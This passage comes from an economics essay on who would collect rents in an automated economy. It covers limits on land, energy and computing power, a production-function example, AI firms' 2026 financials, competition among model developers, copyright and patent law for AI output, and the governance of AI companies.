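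In an automated economy, machines could play the role that population growth played in Ricardo's theory of rent. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an overview from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that before industrialisation land was the critical bottleneck, while labour was reproducible. Robots that build robots could multiply much faster than people ever did. Whether they would make landlords rich again depends on which resources they need and how soon those run short.

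### What might run short?

Nobody can make more land, apart from small areas reclaimed from the sea, but most land is cheap. The economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of a typical American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. City land is expensive mainly because it is close to other people. That advantage could shrink if firms no longer need workers nearby and can put robot factories in the emptiest parts of the world. Trammell and Patel think land might eventually become much more valuable if solar panels and factories start to fill the planet. Until then, much of it would earn little rent because, like the best land in Ricardo's newly settled country, it would be useful but plentiful.

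Energy supply can grow for a long time. The world uses about 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 8,600 times as much. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates how soon demand would reach this and other physical ceilings. If demand grows at a steady rate r, the time to reach a ceiling is ln(ceiling ÷ present use) ÷ r, where ln is the natural logarithm. The paper's figures give the following results.

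| Ceiling | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,600 | 300 | 60 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to boiling point | 22,000 | 330 | 70 |
| The Sun's entire output | 19 trillion | 1,000 | 200 |

World energy use grew by about 2 percent a year between 1964 and 2024. The 15 percent rate is the recent growth of AI's electricity use, and AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. The last column assumes that all energy demand starts growing at 15 percent a year today, so its dates are decades too early even for an economy that AI comes to dominate. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit from a move into space. But the time to reach a ceiling grows only with the logarithm of that ceiling, so an error of a factor of ten in any ceiling would change the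 last column by only 15 years.

Even with nuclear fusion, Earth's capacity to get rid of heat would be scarce at very high levels of energy use. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the oceans hold enough deuterium, a fusion fuel, to meet present demand for about 25 billion years. If demand grew 15 percent a year, the deuterium would last less than 150 years, and heat from the reactors would make the planet uninhabitable long before the fuel ran out.

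The supply of minerals depends largely on energy. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that rare-earth metals, widely used in electronics, occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust. People can keep extracting them as long as they have the energy to mine and refine poorer ores. The owner of a rich deposit then earns the kind of rent Ricardo described. Suppose a kilogram of metal takes $10 of machine time to extract from a rich deposit and $50 from a poor one. If buyers need both deposits, the metal sells for $50 and the rich deposit earns a rent of $40. If machine time becomes a hundred times cheaper, the two costs fall to 10 and 50 cents, and the rent falls to 40 cents. The rent would recover only if demand grew enough to require much worse deposits.

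The supply of some materials may still reach a final limit. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, expect that all the lithium worth extracting will eventually be inside products, because ordinary industry can neither create nor destroy it. After that, the lithium for new batteries would have to come from old ones.

Computing power has grown faster than any other resource on the list. Trammell and Korinek report that the stock of computing power in chips made by Nvidia, the main supplier for AI, doubled about every ten months for six years, roughly a 150-fold increase. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the processors used for AI depreciate by 30 percent a year, so a stock of them would keep only about a sixth of its value after five years. Chips therefore don't fit Ricardo's definition of rent as payment for the "original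 and indestructible powers of the soil". Someone who wanted a lasting income from scarce computing power would do better to control the factories, or the equipment and designs they depend on, than to hoard chips.

Sites with grid connections can earn large rents for a few years. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) lists energy connections among the things whose supply is fixed or slow to adjust. Suppose a data centre would earn 100 million dollars a year after all its costs. One site has power now, while an otherwise identical site must wait four years for a new transmission line. Ignoring interest, a developer would pay up to 400 million dollars more for the first site, and this premium would vanish when the line opened. Economists call such income a quasi-rent because the supply is fixed only temporarily. A quasi-rent can still have lasting effects if its owner spends it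 on a more durable asset.

The supply of status goods cannot grow in the usual way, since only one household can own the best house in town. Trammell and Patel suggest that in an unequal future, "quadrillionaires" might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but would not want the million or so single-family homes around Kansas City. But people can compete for many kinds of status, as they do in Frase's communist society. Rents on the most prestigious goods would come mainly from other rich people, so they could make a few owners very wealthy without depriving anyone of food or medicine.

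Human company might be scarce too. Trammell and Korinek mention Korinek's conjecture that people will still want other people for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. Total spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen close to zero, even though engines took over most of their work. If customers likewise keep paying for human work, people with popular talents could earn rents even if they own nothing but their time.

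Space would greatly expand the supply of both energy and materials, but only as fast as people could build there. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Companies are already planning data centres in orbit, and SpaceX has applied to American regulators to launch many of them. The most convenient orbits and the nearest asteroids could earn Ricardian rents because they would be cheaper to use than distant ones. Matter and energy are still finite in space, as Hanson argues, but that doesn't tell us when the limit would start to matter. If energy use grew 15 percent a year, going from all the sunlight on Earth to the Sun's whole output would take only about another 140 years, though demand might stop growing long before then.

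### When machines multiply and the resource does not

A simple production function can show how owners of machines and owners of a fixed resource would divide the income:

Y = A[aK^p + (1−a)T^p]^(1/p)

Here Y is output, K is the number of machines and T is the amount of the resource. A measures overall productivity, and a sets the relative importance of machines. The number p determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−p), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When the elasticity is below 1, additional machines are of little use without more of the resource. When it is above 1, additional machines can largely make up for a shortage of the resource. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input's share of income is constant.

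Suppose A = 1, a = 0.9 and T = 1, and under competition each owner earns, for each unit of input, what an extra unit adds to output. With one machine, output is 1 and the resource owners get 10 percent of it. Then the number of machines rises to 100.

If the elasticity is 0.5, p is −1. Output is 1/(0.9/100 + 0.1) = 1/0.109, or about 9.2, and the resource's share is 0.1/0.109, or about 92 percent. If the elasticity is 2, p is 0.5. Output is (0.9 × 10 + 0.1)², or about 83, and the resource's share is 0.1/9.1, or about 1 percent.

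| Case | Output | Resource owners' share | Resource owners' income | Machine owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 1 machine | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 100 machines, elasticity 0.5 | 9.2 | 92% | 8.4 | 0.76 |
| 100 machines, elasticity 1 | 63 | 10% | 6.3 | 57 |
| 100 machines, elasticity 2 | 83 | 1% | 0.91 | 82 |

Resource owners become richer in all three cases. Their income rises about 84-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and about ninefold at an elasticity of 2. Landowners could therefore gain from automation even if their share of the economy collapsed.

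When the elasticity is 0.5, the machine owners end up with a hundred times as many machines and earn less than they did with one. As a group they would earn most with nine machines, when their income reaches 2.5, but each can still gain by building another. Trammell and Patel describe the same problem among oasis owners. If they all dig more wells, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

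Owners of a physical resource cannot have both a dominant share of income and an economy that keeps growing freely. They take most of the income only in the case where output grows least, and both results occur because their resource limits production. At an elasticity of 0.5, output has nearly stopped growing at 9.2 and could never exceed 10, even with an infinite number of machines. At an elasticity of 2, the economy has much more to share, but the resource is no longer important enough for its owners to receive a large part of it.

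The limit might be very high, so resource owners could become dominant without everyone being poor. With A and T still at 1, the resource's share is (1−a) × Y^(1/σ − 1), where σ is the elasticity. Suppose the resource starts with 5 percent of income. If σ is 0.5, the share reaches one half when output has grown tenfold. If σ is 0.8, that happens only after output has grown ten-thousandfold. In the second case, abundance would be compatible with physical rent, because landlords and owners of energy could take half of a very large income even if there were no patents.

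The example leaves out people who own neither machines nor resources. The function contains no workers, so in every row of the table these people would receive only what an owner or a government gave them.

### What do economists assume?

Most recent economic work on AGI focuses on a different elasticity, the one between machines and workers. Trammell and Korinek put it at no more than 1 today, and they define transformative AI as AI that would make machines a close enough substitute for workers to drive growth alone. They then add a fixed resource, which eventually stops growth and takes 100 percent of income if it complements machines strongly enough. They consider this unlikely in the foreseeable future, but they think it would be optimistic to assume that resources don't slow growth. They therefore choose an elasticity of exactly 1 for the resource, following Hanson's 2001 model.

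The assumed elasticity fixes the share of income that goes to natural resources. If they receive 5 percent, they go on receiving 5 percent however many machines there are. In Trammell and Korinek's model, full automation raises the share of capital from 33 to 95 percent, and output eventually grows at 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with about 1.5 times before. Landlords get richer as quickly as the economy grows, but they never come to dominate it. This result follows from the assumed elasticity, so the model can't be used to predict whether they would.

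The 5 percent figure has better support. Eden and Kuruc used World Bank categories to add up the income from energy and mineral deposits, timber, cropland and pasture. They found that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of world income and that this share has shown no trend for half a century. The world's population doubled over the same period, which should have raised the share if resources had been a severe bottleneck.

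This finding may not apply to an automated economy, for two reasons. The elasticity could be low even though the share stayed flat, if inventors kept finding ways to save resources as they became scarcer. Eden and Kuruc's forecast also assumes that future populations will stay close to those of the past, which is reasonable for people but much less so for robots. Fifty years of data on a doubling of the population are not enough to predict what would happen if the number of robots grew a thousandfold.

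Trammell seems to expect a different result in the very long run. His essay with Patel says that the resource share may stay low for a long time but will "presumably" rise to 100 percent as humanity approaches technological maturity and fills the world with solar panels and robot factories. An elasticity of 1 would keep the share at 5 percent forever, so this prediction requires that it become harder at some point to substitute machines for resources. That is plausible, because saving energy is easy while most machines waste it and much harder once they are close to the physical limit of efficiency.

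The 5 percent also excludes city land. Trammell and Patel say the share would be much higher if it were included, because governments and landlords can charge for the advantages of being near other people. In an automated economy, the land under clusters of businesses might have a similar value. They expect this part of the rent to shrink as capital becomes more mobile. In the extreme case, the share would return to about 5 percent.

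Other economists think that land and workers already substitute for each other quite easily. Hirano and Toda (2023), in *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation*, assume an elasticity of substitution above 1. Under that assumption, if workers' productivity grows faster than land's, rents grow more slowly than incomes, and land's share of income eventually vanishes. *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover* (2025), by the same economists, examines farmland in Iowa, where cash rents fell by 37 percent relative to US output between 1994 and 2025. Part of the explanation may be that people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they become richer, which would reduce rents whatever the elasticity in production.

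The price of Iowa farmland moved in the opposite direction. It doubled relative to US output, and the annual rent fell from 7.5 to 2.3 percent of the land's value. Hirano and Toda attribute about half of the 2025 price to a bubble, meaning the part that future rents cannot explain. The rise in land prices therefore doesn't show that farm rents were taking a larger share of the economy. Owners became richer largely because buyers were willing to pay more for the same rent.

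Some studies of automation leave out fixed resources. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) recommends considering taxes on land and energy because both are scarce and AI needs them, but its formal model includes neither. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) instead assigns a rent to the owners of AI. Its main scenario holds that rent at about an eighth of total output, at least two and a half times the share that all the natural resources in Eden and Kuruc's data receive. The one-eighth share is also an assumption, and the simulation allows for a larger one if firms built around AI displace their competitors. But it suggests that control of AI systems might become a more important source of rent than land or minerals long before physical limits begin to matter.

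Scarce computing power might benefit workers as well as its owners. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes an economy in which total computing power has a ceiling from one in which it grows without limit. If there is a ceiling, people can keep some jobs simply because automating them would use too much computing power. If there is no ceiling, human work survives only if some essential physical task is impossible to automate.

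### How could rents dissolve?

Even a resource in fixed supply can lose its rent. Song examines this in an economy with three goods: one that machines make, one in fixed supply, such as land, and a general resource that people can either consume directly or use to produce the machine-made good. In Song's model, total rent on the fixed good equals

(β/γ)(M − qX),

where M is the stock of the general resource, X is the quantity of machine-made goods and q is the amount of the general resource needed to make each of them. The ratio β/γ measures how much people care about land compared with direct consumption of the general resource.

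Suppose people care about both equally and M is 100. If machine-made goods use up 60, landlords receive the other 40 in rent. Now suppose automation makes production ten times as efficient. If people want the same quantity of goods, production uses only 6, leaving 94 for rent. But if the lower price leads them to buy 15 times as much, production uses 90 and rent falls to 10. Cheaper goods make landlords richer only if people spend less on those goods in total.

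People's appetite for food is limited, so cheaper food tends to leave more money for housing. The appetite for computation may be much larger. AI's electricity use has been growing by about 15 percent a year even as chips became more efficient. If people and firms keep finding new uses for AI, they could spend much of what automation saves on more computation, and landlords would wait a long time for the windfall Song describes. Landlords would do better if demand for AI levelled off.

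Computing power might or might not keep earning rent. In one of Song's simulations, the number of chips and the demand for their output stay fixed while technical progress lets each chip produce more, and the chips' rent falls from 64 units to almost nothing. In another, demand exceeds a hard limit on how much the system can produce, and rent rises from 446 units to 607. These numbers illustrate the model and do not predict anyone's income. Chip owners can expect a lasting rent only if better software and hardware fail to relieve today's shortage.

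The same is true of the fixed resource in the production function. With 100 machines and an elasticity of 0.5, its owners earned 8.4. If a discovery allowed each unit of the resource to do the work of ten, their income would rise to about 28, because the machines could produce more. If each unit did the work of a thousand, their income would fall to about 1.2 and the resource would again receive roughly 1 percent of output. Moderate progress raises the income of a bottleneck's owners, but enough progress lowers it by removing the bottleneck. Owners who understood this might welcome more efficient machines and resist a true substitute.

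Licence fees do not disappear in this way. Song assumes that competition keeps the price of machine-made goods close to their cost, but notes that market power could keep it higher. If buyers in the model also pay a fee to the owners of computing power, the total available to spend on land does not fall, because those owners spend what they collect. A licence fee on replicated goods should similarly determine who could afford the best land, while landlords would still collect their rent on top of the fee.

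Legal scarcity is therefore a more likely basis than physical scarcity for rentism as Frase described it, at least while the economy is far from its physical limits. The owner of an essential patent could take most of society's income even while machines could still supply everyone, whereas a landlord can do so only when machines are running out of room, energy or materials.

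## Is the AI industry collecting rents today?

If legal scarcity is the more likely basis for rentism, early signs of it might appear in the AI industry, whose models are expensive to create but cheap to copy. In the third quarter of 2026, however, chip and memory makers earned the largest profits. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both had operating losses, meaning they spent more on running their businesses than customers paid them.

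### A test for rent

A company collects a rent when its price stays above full cost because something keeps rivals out. Full cost includes research, the wear on equipment and the return investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk.

Suppose a developer spends 3 billion dollars training a model, including a normal return for its investors. It sells a billion units of output at 5 dollars each, and the computing for each unit costs 2 dollars. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying the product, is 60 percent, but the 3 billion dollars left over only covers the training, so it is not a rent. If the developer could sell the same number of units at 6 dollars each, it would have a billion dollars left after covering all its costs. That would be a rent if rivals were unable to offer the same thing for less.

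An AI company can lose money and still collect rents. A landlord who spends more than his rents on buying more land is still collecting them, and an AI company may spend the income from one model on training the next. It may also pass its rent on to a supplier. Its accounts therefore need to be read alongside evidence about what stops others from competing with it.

### Who makes money from AI?

| Company | What it sells | Revenue, third quarter (billions) | Operating profit (billions) | Profit as share of revenue |
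|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models | $10 | −$10.9 (adjusted) | −109% |
| Anthropic | Models | $17 | −$0.6 | −3% |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | $46 | $17.8 | 39% |
| Nvidia | Chips | $116 | $77.5 | 67% |
| SK hynix | Memory | $79 | $62.8 | 80% |

Anthropic made a small loss of 567 million dollars in the third quarter, after a profit of 974 million in the previous quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes the figures from the company's filing for its stock-market listing. The loss includes 2 billion in charges for a scheme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made about 1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. Its net loss was far larger, at 23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which is unrelated to what customers pay.

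OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports, from documents seen by the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the quarter before. The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, a Chinese financial site, 2026), so the full loss was closer to $13.5 billion. Anthropic's margin on a roughly comparable basis was plus 15 percent. The two companies' revenues are harder to compare, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

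Neither company's accounts show a clear rent, though each may charge well above the cost of running its models. *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, by thomaaaskirk, cites estimates that Anthropic makes a 70 percent gross margin on computing. If those estimates are right, Anthropic resembles the developer in the example, which spent its large margin on training.

Anthropic also pays others a premium for computing power bought at short notice, which it mainly blames for its loss. This computing power "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Owners of finished data centres can collect the difference during a shortage. It is a quasi-rent, because new data centres should eventually remove it. Anthropic is trying to escape the premium by committing to spend about 895 billion dollars, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The Associated Press' *Anthropic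 posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that 70 billion of this is due within a year.

Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, do better. Amazon's cloud division earned 17.8 billion dollars, up from 11.4 billion a year earlier, on sales of 46 billion (Newsroom America, *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%*, 2026). But Amazon as a whole spent 42.4 billion more than it took in over the preceding twelve months, mainly because of investment in AI. Amazon's accounts also spread the cost of a data centre over its expected life, so today's margin is overstated if the chips lose their value sooner.

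The cloud market is concentrated but not closed to competition. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google doubled its cloud sales in a year and gained market share. Businesses spent 168 billion dollars on cloud infrastructure that quarter, and Amazon had about 27 percent of the market. Part of Amazon's profit may still be rent, because customers find it expensive to leave. Cloud companies charge for moving data out, and many customers have committed to spending a fixed amount.

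The case that Nvidia collects rents is stronger. It reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent and spent only 9.2 billion dollars on research, sales and administration, which left an operating profit of 77.5 billion. Its investors surely would have kept the company in business for less. Some of the profit rewards a better product, and some is probably rent from its software, its patents and its access to the most advanced factories, where the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a near-monopoly. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A decline of three or four points is too small to suggest that competitors have overcome these advantages.

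SK hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, has the highest margin in the table. It reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion (SK hynix, 2026), so it took in almost five won for each won of operating cost. Higher memory prices drove the result, along with sales of more advanced products (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*). The company expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 because the technology is getting harder and factories take years to build.

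The memory chip industry has been through many booms, and each ended when new factories opened. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, thinks the old cycle is giving way, for now, to a business limited by supply and governed by contracts. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Such contracts can make a quasi-rent last longer, but they don't stop anyone from building a factory. Until supply catches up, the profit is very large, and its cause is closer to Ricardo's shortage of good land than to Frase's licences.

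Owners of power stations have received a similar windfall. PJM, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states, uses auctions to set the price power stations receive for promising to be available. That price rose from about 29 dollars per megawatt a day for 2024–25 to 333 dollars for 2027–28, partly because of demand from data centres. An old power station could collect eleven times as much for the same promise. Landowners also gain if their sites already have a grid connection.

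Customers of AI are not yet paying for all these profits. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in 27 billion dollars in the quarter, while Nvidia and SK hynix together earned 140 billion in operating profit. Much of the difference comes from the big technology companies' investment budgets. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than 210 billion dollars on capital equipment in those three months and plan to spend 720 to 740 billion over the whole year. They are buying because they expect income later. If that income does not arrive, they will order fewer chips, and the suppliers' margins will probably shrink even without new competitors.

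### Why is it hard to charge more for a model?

Suppose two developers can each supply equally good output for $2 of computing per unit. If both charge $5, either can win the other's customers by charging $4.90, and the price cuts stop only near $2, where neither recovers the cost of training. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two competitors are enough to wipe out the profit. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that the market for AI models comes unusually close to meeting the paradox's assumptions. At least three companies offer models of similar quality at similar cost to themselves, and customers can switch easily.

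Prices have behaved much as this theory predicts. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* shows that the price of output at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell from $30 to 10 cents per million tokens in three years. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Some of that fall reflects cheaper computing, so it doesn't alone show that margins shrank. Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which says that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. OpenAI has also made "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A company with a secure monopoly would have less reason to cut prices.

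Customers' bills have still risen. Uber's technology chief said in April 2026 that the company had used up its annual AI budget in four months, after a coding tool spread to 5,000 engineers. IMD's *ai keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up* (2026) presents this as typical. Uber spent more because its engineers used far more AI, and a large bill at low prices is not evidence that AI companies are collecting rents.

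Open-weight models put further pressure on prices. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The best of them are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. Madrona's *Frontier No More?* reports that one of these, MiniMax M3, narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a programming test at about one-fifteenth of the cost of leading closed models, though it did clearly worse than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at abstract reasoning. Madrona is a venture capital firm, and cheap models would benefit many of the start-ups that such firms finance. Even so, the comparison suggests that it will be hard to charge a high price for routine work.

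Rivals can also learn from a closed model without seeing its weights, by collecting its answers and training their own model to imitate them. This process, called distillation, costs a fraction of what the original training did, so the imitator can charge less and still make a profit. Distillation produces only an approximate copy, unlike stealing the weights, but that may be good enough.

Such a lead lasts for much less time than a patent. If competitors match a new model after six months, a developer that spent 3 billion dollars on training has to earn 500 million dollars a month above its running costs to recover that money before they catch up. These earnings are at most a short-lived quasi-rent. A company that always produced the best model could collect something like a permanent rent, but so far no company has stayed ahead for long.

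### What protects the developers?

Anthropic and OpenAI protect their leading models by keeping the weights secret. Both also forbid customers to use the output to build competing models, much as the licence in Frase's story forbids households to make another replicator. These terms are probably the closest thing in today's AI industry to Frase's mechanism. But they bind only the people who accept them, and much AI output ends up on public websites where others can collect it.

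Rising training costs may keep out more competitors than any contract does. *The Commanding Heights* (Manidis and Roberts, 2026) estimates that these costs multiply by about 3.5 each year. At that rate, the successor to a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $43 billion in three years. Few companies could pay that much, though a company that imitated an existing model would not have to.

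Governments can keep rivals out too. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. That order cost an established company sales, but if releases regularly required government approval, the rule might favour companies that could pay for lawyers and wait, just as a limit on taxi licences favours drivers who already have one. It would protect American developers less abroad, where customers could still download Chinese models.

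Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to look for protection elsewhere, by selling products that customers can't easily replace. An AI agent that has worked with every team in a company for two years will have learned the company's habits, documents and unwritten rules. The company could switch to an equally capable model, but it would have to teach the new one from the beginning. Staff may also have forgotten how to do the work without help. In the extreme case, the company effectively cannot replace the agent, and the agent's supplier can raise the price almost to the cost of starting again.

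This has worked for makers of business software, who have kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades. It is less certain that AI developers can do the same. Large customers may insist on being able to take their data elsewhere, and much of that data already sits with older software companies such as Salesforce and SAP. Microsoft can also include an AI assistant in programs that businesses already pay for.

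Competition could also drive out the weaker developers. If prices stay below full cost for several years, those developers will run out of money, and the ones left could raise their prices. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that one company will gain such control over prices, because cheaper models are always close behind. They also calculate that with a profit margin of only 5 percent, the industry would need annual revenue of 16 to 32 trillion dollars to recover 4 to 8 trillion of investment in five years. The upper revenue figure is about a quarter of the world's present output.

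Investors seem to expect higher profits. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of 1.25 trillion dollars and that Anthropic was aiming for 1.4 trillion. Even a 5 percent return on that valuation would require Anthropic to make 70 billion dollars a year in profit, slightly more than its entire revenue at the third quarter's pace. Growth could produce that profit without any rent, but only if competition leaves Anthropic a reasonable margin. The prospect of such profits also motivates proposals to give citizens shares in AI firms. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares these proposals with cash payments.

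### Do lasting gains go to someone else?

Manidis and Roberts think most investors are looking for AI wealth in the wrong place. They argue that new models become commodities within months and that the most durable wealth will go to people who control what AI must pass through to be useful. They call these positions the "Commanding Heights", the phrase Lenin used in 1922 for the vital industries the Soviet state kept while it allowed private trade. They draw on history that is discouraging for inventors, noting that Gutenberg went bankrupt and that the men who made the great railway fortunes never built a locomotive.

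They name the payment system as one possible source of rent. They expect AI to increase global demand for digital dollars, and they expect the owners of the new payment channels to collect a fee that rises with inflation. If AI agents carried out most transactions, even a 0.1 percent fee could bring in more than selling the agents. The fee would be a rent only if the agents couldn't switch to a cheaper channel.

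Manidis and Roberts define a Height as a scarce position whose holders durably capture the gains from AI, so their claim that durable gains go to the holders of Heights is true by definition. Identifying the Heights in advance is difficult, and they admit that the investor Warren Buffett failed to do so with newspapers. He went on buying them until 2012 and sold them all in 2020 for less than half of what he had paid. The third-quarter results support the claim that model developers are not where the money is, but chip and memory makers may hold only a temporary bottleneck, which Manidis and Roberts distinguish from a Height.

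Manidis and Roberts also disagree with Narayanan and Kapur about who will benefit. Both pairs expect little lasting profit from selling access to models, but Narayanan and Kapur think the developers might still succeed by moving into business software, while Manidis and Roberts expect the larger fortunes to go to outsiders. This difference matters more for shareholders than for the theory of rentism, since the public would pay the rents in either case.

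### Does the law make AI output scarce?

Frase's rentiers own the patterns that everyone copies, but under current US law, a pattern made entirely by a machine often has no owner. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture, naming his AI system as its author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025 because the law requires a human author, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

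In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt does not normally give a person enough control over the result to make them its author. The person can still own whatever they add, such as changes to a picture or the arrangement of several pictures in a book. Someone else could copy the unaltered pictures but not the arrangement.

Patent law has a similar rule. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against Thaler in a patent case too, holding that only a human being can be an inventor. Guidance from the US Patent and Trademark Office in November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A chemist who uses it may patent a drug if she conceived the invention herself, but nobody may patent a drug that AI generated without a human conceiving it.

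Applied strictly, these rules would undermine rentism once machines could do all the designing, because anyone could copy a machine-designed chair or cup of Earl Grey for free. In practice, a company could name an employee as the inventor, and a patent examiner would struggle to find out how much she contributed. It could also keep its manufacturing process secret. US drug regulators give many new drugs five years of protection against most generic copies, whoever invented them. And Congress could change the law, as Frase expected powerful rentiers to demand.

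In the disputes over training data, the companies that own the machines are paying the owners of older works, which is the reverse of Frase's story. Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars, roughly 3,000 dollars a book, for downloading pirated copies of about half a million books. The judge in that case had found in June 2025 that training on books could be fair use, meaning copying that the law allows without permission. The company therefore paid for how it obtained the books, and authors receive nothing each time Claude answers a question. The settlement is about 9 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter.

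Other courts might still require continuing payments. Another California judge found fair use in June 2025, in a case against Meta, but added that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on the case summaries in Westlaw, a rival's database (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). The court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so the question remains open for generative AI.

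The ROSS case comes closer to rentism than the settlement over books. Court opinions are free for anyone to use, but a company that had summarised them could stop a competitor from learning from its summaries. If courts applied the same rule to generative AI, large developers could afford licences, but small ones and the makers of free models might not be able to. Authors would collect fees, and the largest developers would gain some protection from competition.

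### What do intellectual-property statistics measure?

Frase supported his scenario with figures that seem to show the economy already far along toward rentism. Around 2010, industries that make intensive use of intellectual property produced 35 percent of US output and 39 percent of Europe's (figures repeated in Szetela's 2020 review of the book). The US Patent and Trademark Office later estimated the American share at 41 percent for 2019, and a 2022 report by the European Union's patent and trademark offices estimated the European share at 47 percent for 2017–19.

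These figures are a poor measure of rent. Statisticians classify an industry as intensive in intellectual property if it has more patents, trademarks or other such rights per employee than average. They then count everything the industry produces, including factory workers' wages and the profit on goods that anyone may copy. In the report behind Frase's American figure, the largest employer among these industries was grocery stores. They qualified because of their trademarks, but a supermarket with a famous name may still earn very little on a carton of milk.

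The share could also rise when rents don't. If a drug company used its patents to double its prices and its customers bought less of everything else, the share and the rent would both rise. But the share would also rise if the company hired thousands of researchers and made no profit. A better measure would start with the fees that owners charge and subtract the cost of the research behind them, including the research that failed.

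## Who would hold the rights to AI and natural resources?

Frase's rentiers own designs, but in an automated economy people could also grow rich by owning chips, power stations or land. Resource rights are legal claims to use, charge for or exclude others from land, energy, minerals, computing power, AI models or designs. Founders, landlords, governments, ordinary citizens or even AI systems could hold these rights.

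Ownership usually combines a right to receive income with a right to decide how people use the property. A landlord normally has both. A company can separate them, as Anthropic has, by issuing some shares with a claim on profits but no vote, and others with votes but no claim on profits.

| Holder | What it would hold | How it would get it | Hierarchy that would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and shareholders of AI firms | Models, patents, trade secrets, votes | Starting a company, investing, inheriting | A few people in control, more with an income, and the rest as customers |
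| Owners of land, chips and energy | Sites, factories, power stations | Building, buying, inheriting | Many separate landlords, strongest where substitutes are scarce |
| States | Taxes, licences, minerals, company shares | Legislation, purchase, gifts | Officials above citizens, unless voters can remove them |
| All citizens | Personal shares or a claim on a public fund | Legislation, gifts | Little, if the shares are equal and carry votes |
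| AI systems | Property of their own, or control of other people's | Legal personhood, delegation | People as dependants, whether rich or poor |

### Who controls an AI company?

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public in November at 83 dollars each (Anthropic, 2026), but the buyers got little control. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. The ordinary shares together have the other 49.9 percent. Shareholders elect three of the seven directors in the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint their own successors, chooses the other four. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, but their shares carry no general vote.

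In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take charge once enough founders have left. This arrangement may protect the company's mission from investors who care only about profit. Under it, someone who owned a seventh of Anthropic could also have less say than a founder who had sold every ordinary share.

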